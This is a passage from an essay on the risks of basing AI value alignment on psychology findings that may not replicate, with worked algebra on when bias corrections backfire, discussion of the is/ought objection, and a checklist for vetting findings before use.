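Testing may not reveal the problem. Deck and colleagues describe research that measures AI agents' moral soundness by how closely their answers match human consensus. On such a test, a system that avoided the 0.3-point error about Dana would score worse than one that copied it.

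### A starting point that rests on several findings

A designer who builds a theory of human values into a system usually needs several findings to be true at once. If the findings are independent and each holds with the same probability, then:

probability that all hold = (probability that one holds)^(number of findings)

If a design depends on five findings and each has a 0.5 probability of being correct, the probability that all five are correct is only 0.03. If each has a probability of 0.9, the combined probability rises to 0.59, still not much better than a coin toss. Each finding would need a probability of about 0.98 for the combined probability to reach 0.9.

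Real findings are rarely independent. If all five came from one research tradition with the same measures, they might all hold or all fail, and the probability that all five hold could be as high as 0.5 instead of 0.03. A designer can also make the system less fragile by building it to work as long as at least three of the five findings hold. The probability that it works is then 0.5 when each finding has a probability of 0.5, and 0.99 when each has a probability of 0.9.

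Defenders of this approach can reply that a starting point is only a starting point, since the system goes on learning. How far this helps depends on how much confidence the designer gives the initial assumption. In a simple model, the system treats its assumption as though it were worth *k* earlier answers and then averages it with *n* real ones. The share of the original mistake that remains is:

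remaining share = k / (k + n)

| Weight of the starting assumption (k) | After 10 answers | After 100 answers | After 1,000 answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A strong assumption lets the system manage with fewer examples if the assumption is right, as Sarma and Hay hoped, but makes the system slow to recover if the assumption is wrong. The model is also optimistic, because it assumes that the system can represent the correct answer. A system that could only describe people in terms of Panksepp's seven emotions would never learn that the list was wrong, however much it observed.

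Some proposals rely on very few experiments. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) draws on situationism, the view that moral decisions depend largely on people's circumstances and not on a fixed character. It illustrates this view with two studies, Milgram's experiment on obedience and a study in which seminary students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan were much less likely to help a stranger if they were running late. Context-based effects like the second have a poor replication record, so a designer should look for direct replications before relying on that study.

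### When a correction makes things worse

A designer who learns that something biases people's judgements may want to remove the bias before training a system on them. Let *t* be the true size of the bias and *d* the published estimate. If she does nothing, the error is *t*. If she subtracts the published estimate, the error is *t* − *d*. The correction reduces squared error only if:

(t − d)² < t²

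t² − 2td + d² < t²

d² < 2td

t > d/2, when d is positive

The correction helps only if the true bias is more than half as large as the published one. If it is less than half, the correction overshoots so far that the answers end up more biased than before.

The table applies this rule to some results from earlier replications, treating the replication's estimate as the true effect size. The first two rows give the medians, expressed as correlations, that Tyner and colleagues found in the SCORE project. The other rows use the absolute value of Cohen's d and apply only if the designer regards the effect as a bias, which is debatable for the trolley cases.

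| Effect | Published size | Half of it | Size in replications | Squared error if left alone | Squared error after full correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SCORE median, counted by paper | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| SCORE median, counted by claim | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Cleanliness words | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.292 |
| Killing as a means, without personal force | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
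| Switch case against footbridge case | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.823 | 1.323 |

Correcting for the effect of cleanliness words would multiply the squared error by 81. Even the contrast between the switch and footbridge dilemmas, one of the most reliable effects in the field, barely passes the test.

The SCORE rows are only a rough illustration. They suggest that a full correction does harm when results are counted by paper but helps when they are counted by claim. The 95% confidence interval for the replication median by paper runs from 0.09 to 0.13, which includes the threshold of 0.125, so the uncertainty could also change the answer. The two medians need not come from the same studies, so they don't describe what happened to any particular finding. And a correlation often measures an association, such as one between income and an attitude, where there is no bias to subtract.

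A designer rarely knows *t* and has to consider a range of possible values. The same algebra shows that a full correction helps on average only if those values average more than half of *d*. Suppose a finding is either true at its published size or entirely false. The designer should then subtract the published amount only if she thinks the finding is more likely true than not. About half of the SCORE findings replicated, so at that rate subtracting would be about as likely to hurt as to help.

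She can do better by subtracting her best estimate of the bias instead. If a published bias of 0.4 has a one-in-four chance of being real, and is otherwise zero, her best estimate is 0.1. Leaving the answers alone gives an expected squared error of 0.04. Subtracting the full 0.4 triples that error to 0.12, while subtracting 0.1 reduces it from 0.04 to 0.03. The improvement is small, and replicating the finding first would often help more.

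### If no experiment can show what is right

Kim and colleagues raise a more basic objection to learning values from experiments. The fact that few people tell the truth doesn't imply that lying is ethical. They use the philosopher Daniel Singer's version of the principle, which holds that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a relevantly moral conclusion. Philosophers often call this the gap between "is" and "ought", but Kim and colleagues use the older name for the mistake of ignoring it, the naturalistic fallacy.

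A designer could make the argument valid by adding a premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues agree, but they think the premise is bad. People cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would too. People also don't want to have all the values they see in others, so they have no reason to want machines to have all of them.

"Mimetic" alignment imitates what people do or say, while "anchored" alignment ties a system's conduct to values such as honesty or fairness that matter for their own sake. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, but an anchored one would be honest even where most people are not. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because they did, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle.

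The objection also applies to the voting proposal for self-driving cars, which depends on the premise that the option with the most points is the right one. Kim and colleagues counter with the example of a Pennsylvania convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote. If a survey had measured the delegates' opinions perfectly, the decision would still have been unjust.

All this is correct, and it counts against reliable findings as much as unreliable ones. But replication still matters, because most practical arguments, like Greene's debunking argument, combine a moral premise with a factual one. If the factual premise turns out to be false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, even if the moral premise is still sound.

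Kim and colleagues' own case relies on facts of this kind. They warn against training systems on intuitions partly because experiments show that irrelevant features of the situation influence those intuitions, but many context-based effects have not replicated. Their list of human biases also includes Shu and Gino's 2012 claim that cheating makes people forget moral rules. That claim comes from a separate paper, not the retracted one on signatures, and the problems with the signature data don't show that it is false. But anyone who uses it as a reason to distrust human judgement needs to know whether other teams have replicated it.

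Kim and colleagues propose testing an action by its reasons rather than by intuition. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security and he could no longer get away with it. He can't consistently act on his reasons while believing that everyone else will act on them too, so the theft fails the test. The method requires a factual prediction about what shops would do, but no survey of what people think about theft.

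### What developers train their systems on

A developer might reply that none of this affects real systems, because AI companies do not build them from published psychology. Two public documents largely support that reply.

In 2019, Amanda Askell and Irving argued for experiments on people. Askell later became the main author of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic says the document directly shapes how the models behave. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, the models also use it to produce synthetic training data, which is written by a model rather than a person.

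The version from mid-2026 deliberately departs from ordinary human judgement on some points. Many people think it is acceptable to tell a friend that you love their disappointing present. Anthropic wants Claude not to tell even white lies of this kind, because an AI system talks to a great many people who need to be able to trust it. A system trained to imitate survey answers about white lies would probably have learned to tell them.

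OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public framework for how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what usually leads the company to update it: public feedback, problems that staff notice during development and testing, policy changes, and new capabilities or products. The list does not include published psychology experiments. OpenAI also argues that making a model more intelligent won't determine which trade-offs it should make between values, so people still have to decide.

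The reply is right that neither company appears to be subtracting published effect sizes from its training data. But facts about human judgement can influence AI systems in other ways. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. Most of their views agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes to it where they did not. With 1,000 people, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 3 percentage points. If they came in equal numbers from 20 countries, the margin for each country would be about 14 points. The wording of the questions and the answer options could matter more than either margin of error, as they did for self-driving cars.

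A set of principles can also contain assumptions about people. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) quotes Askell as saying that, despite real disagreement, "there is a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures". Her examples are that people dislike manipulation and like to be respected. This claim is partly empirical, and replications give it some support, since people in dozens of countries ranked the trolley cases in the same order. But people can share a value and disagree about what it requires, as American and Dutch participants did over the tip in pennies.

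Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid persuasion techniques that exploit "psychological weaknesses or biases". Experiments can test whether a technique does so, but developers who looked only at famous findings might overlook one that works well but isn't the subject of a famous paper.

A model may also pass on a false finding in its advice. If someone asks a chatbot how to reduce cheating on a claims form, it could recommend moving the signature to the top. That advice would be wrong even if the company's statement of principles were admirable.

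### Reliable effects and reliable biases

Designers might try to avoid the problem by using only content-based effects, about 90% of which replicated in Cova and colleagues' audit. This is sensible when choosing judgements to imitate, but it works less well when the effects are a starting point, because a design that needs five of them still has only a 59% chance of being entirely sound.

Experimental findings help least with corrections, because the influences a designer usually wants to correct for have nothing to do with the case, such as tiredness or the previous question. These are context-based effects, which mostly failed to replicate. If every effect that failed to replicate were false and every effect that replicated were real at its published size, subtracting the published amount would do more harm than good on average. Not all corrections are for context-based effects. Some people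 regard personal force as a bias, for example, and it is a feature of the case itself.

Replication can't show whether a preference is a value or a prejudice. The preference for saving women in the Moral Machine experiment recurred in a separate survey, but almost everyone in that survey chose to treat men and women equally when given that option.

A reliable bias is the worst kind of error for a designer who is training a system to imitate people, because it pushes every sample in the same direction and can't average out. But if she is trying to correct people's judgements, it is the only kind of error worth correcting. She needs to know which case she is in, and she can't learn that from a successful replication.

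### When an effect depends on the setting

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often suggest that the effect is real but depends on the setting. They may be right, in which case the failed replication is evidence about when the effect occurs.

This defence may save the theory, but it doesn't make the finding usable. Suppose there is a bias of 0.4 in 60% of settings and −0.4 in the other 40%. The average bias is 0.08. Leaving the answers alone gives a squared error of 0.16 everywhere. Subtracting 0.4 removes the error in the first group of settings but raises it to 0.64 in the second, so the average squared error rises to 0.256. To eliminate the error altogether, someone would have to identify the two groups before making the correction.

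A good explanation of a failed replication should therefore lead to a prediction. If a researcher thinks an effect occurs only among people who are paying little attention, for example, she can preregister the difference she expects, randomly assign participants to pay more or less attention, and see whether the difference appears. Until such a test succeeds, a designer cannot know whether the people her system will serve resemble the original sample or the replication sample.

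Surveying people in the setting where an AI system will be used is often more useful than arguing about an old experiment. A company whose system will advise Dutch customers on tipping can ask Dutch people. It would still need a large enough sample and a fair question, but it would not have to guess how well an American result applies in the Netherlands.

### Why designers still need evidence about people

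Kim and colleagues favour a "hybrid" approach, in which moral principles come from ethical reasoning but applying them requires facts about people, including what they think. Their example is a driver who pushes into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap. This may be acceptable where other drivers expect it and make room, but it could cause a crash where nobody expects it.

Popular opinion matters here in three ways, even if the designer disagrees with it. It helps show whether traffic would keep flowing if everyone drove this way. People's preferences are also some evidence, though not very reliable, of what makes them better off. And if everyone accepts a local custom, drivers may implicitly consent to it by driving there. In each case, applying a sound principle to a false report of public opinion could result in a harmful decision.

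"Computational ethics", a 2022 paper by Edmond Awad and colleagues, proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium, a method in philosophy that adjusts principles and considered judgements until they fit together. A designer using this method can revise a principle because of a surprising judgement, or reject a judgement because it conflicts with a strong principle, so the majority isn't automatically treated as right. But an unreliable finding could lead the designer to give up a good principle to fit a judgement that doesn't recur, or to dismiss a sound judgement because of a bias that doesn't exist.

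Developers also have a political reason to ask people. OpenAI writes that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. Without surveys or other public input, a few employees decide, and they have biases too. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi considers a fusion of everyone's intuitions much better than most alternatives, but doubts that it will be good enough when the stakes are high. That seems a fair assessment of survey evidence in general, since surveys can expose developers' blind spots only when the public doesn't share them.

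### Checks before using a finding

The checks a finding needs depend on how it will be used. If a system will imitate the judgements people gave, the most important checks are who answered and how the researchers asked the questions. If the finding will be used as a correction, the most important check is the size of the effect. Every finding that a starting point relies on needs all of these checks.

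1. Look for direct replications, including failed ones. FORRT's atlas is a convenient place to start, but it has gaps. FORRT's *OSF Registries*, a page of the atlas that covers 12 studies, lists several with no replication on record. A missing replication leaves the question open.
2. Check that the replication could have detected an effect half as large as the original, since that is the point below which a full correction does harm. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the sample required. For a published d of 0.4, this means about 400 people in each group instead of 100.
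3. Obtain the raw data and have someone independent examine them. A large sample and a significant result offered no protection in the case of the insurance mileages.
4. Run the simplest analysis that would validly test the claim. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats psychology studies, recommends always reporting this alongside any more complicated analysis. For an experiment with random assignment, that usually means first comparing everyone in each group, as the time-pressure replication did.
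5. Use the size of the effect in the replications and not the published one, and ask whether an effect that small would change any decision.
6. Test the finding where the system will operate. Put the question in more than one way, let people refuse the choice, and ask some of them again on another day, since answers to hard cases are often unstable.
7. Write down the moral premise that connects the finding to the design, and let people who reject it argue against it.
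8. Record which parts of the system depend on the finding, and decide in advance what would count as a failure. A designer who had used the signature advice would have needed to know what to change when the retraction came.
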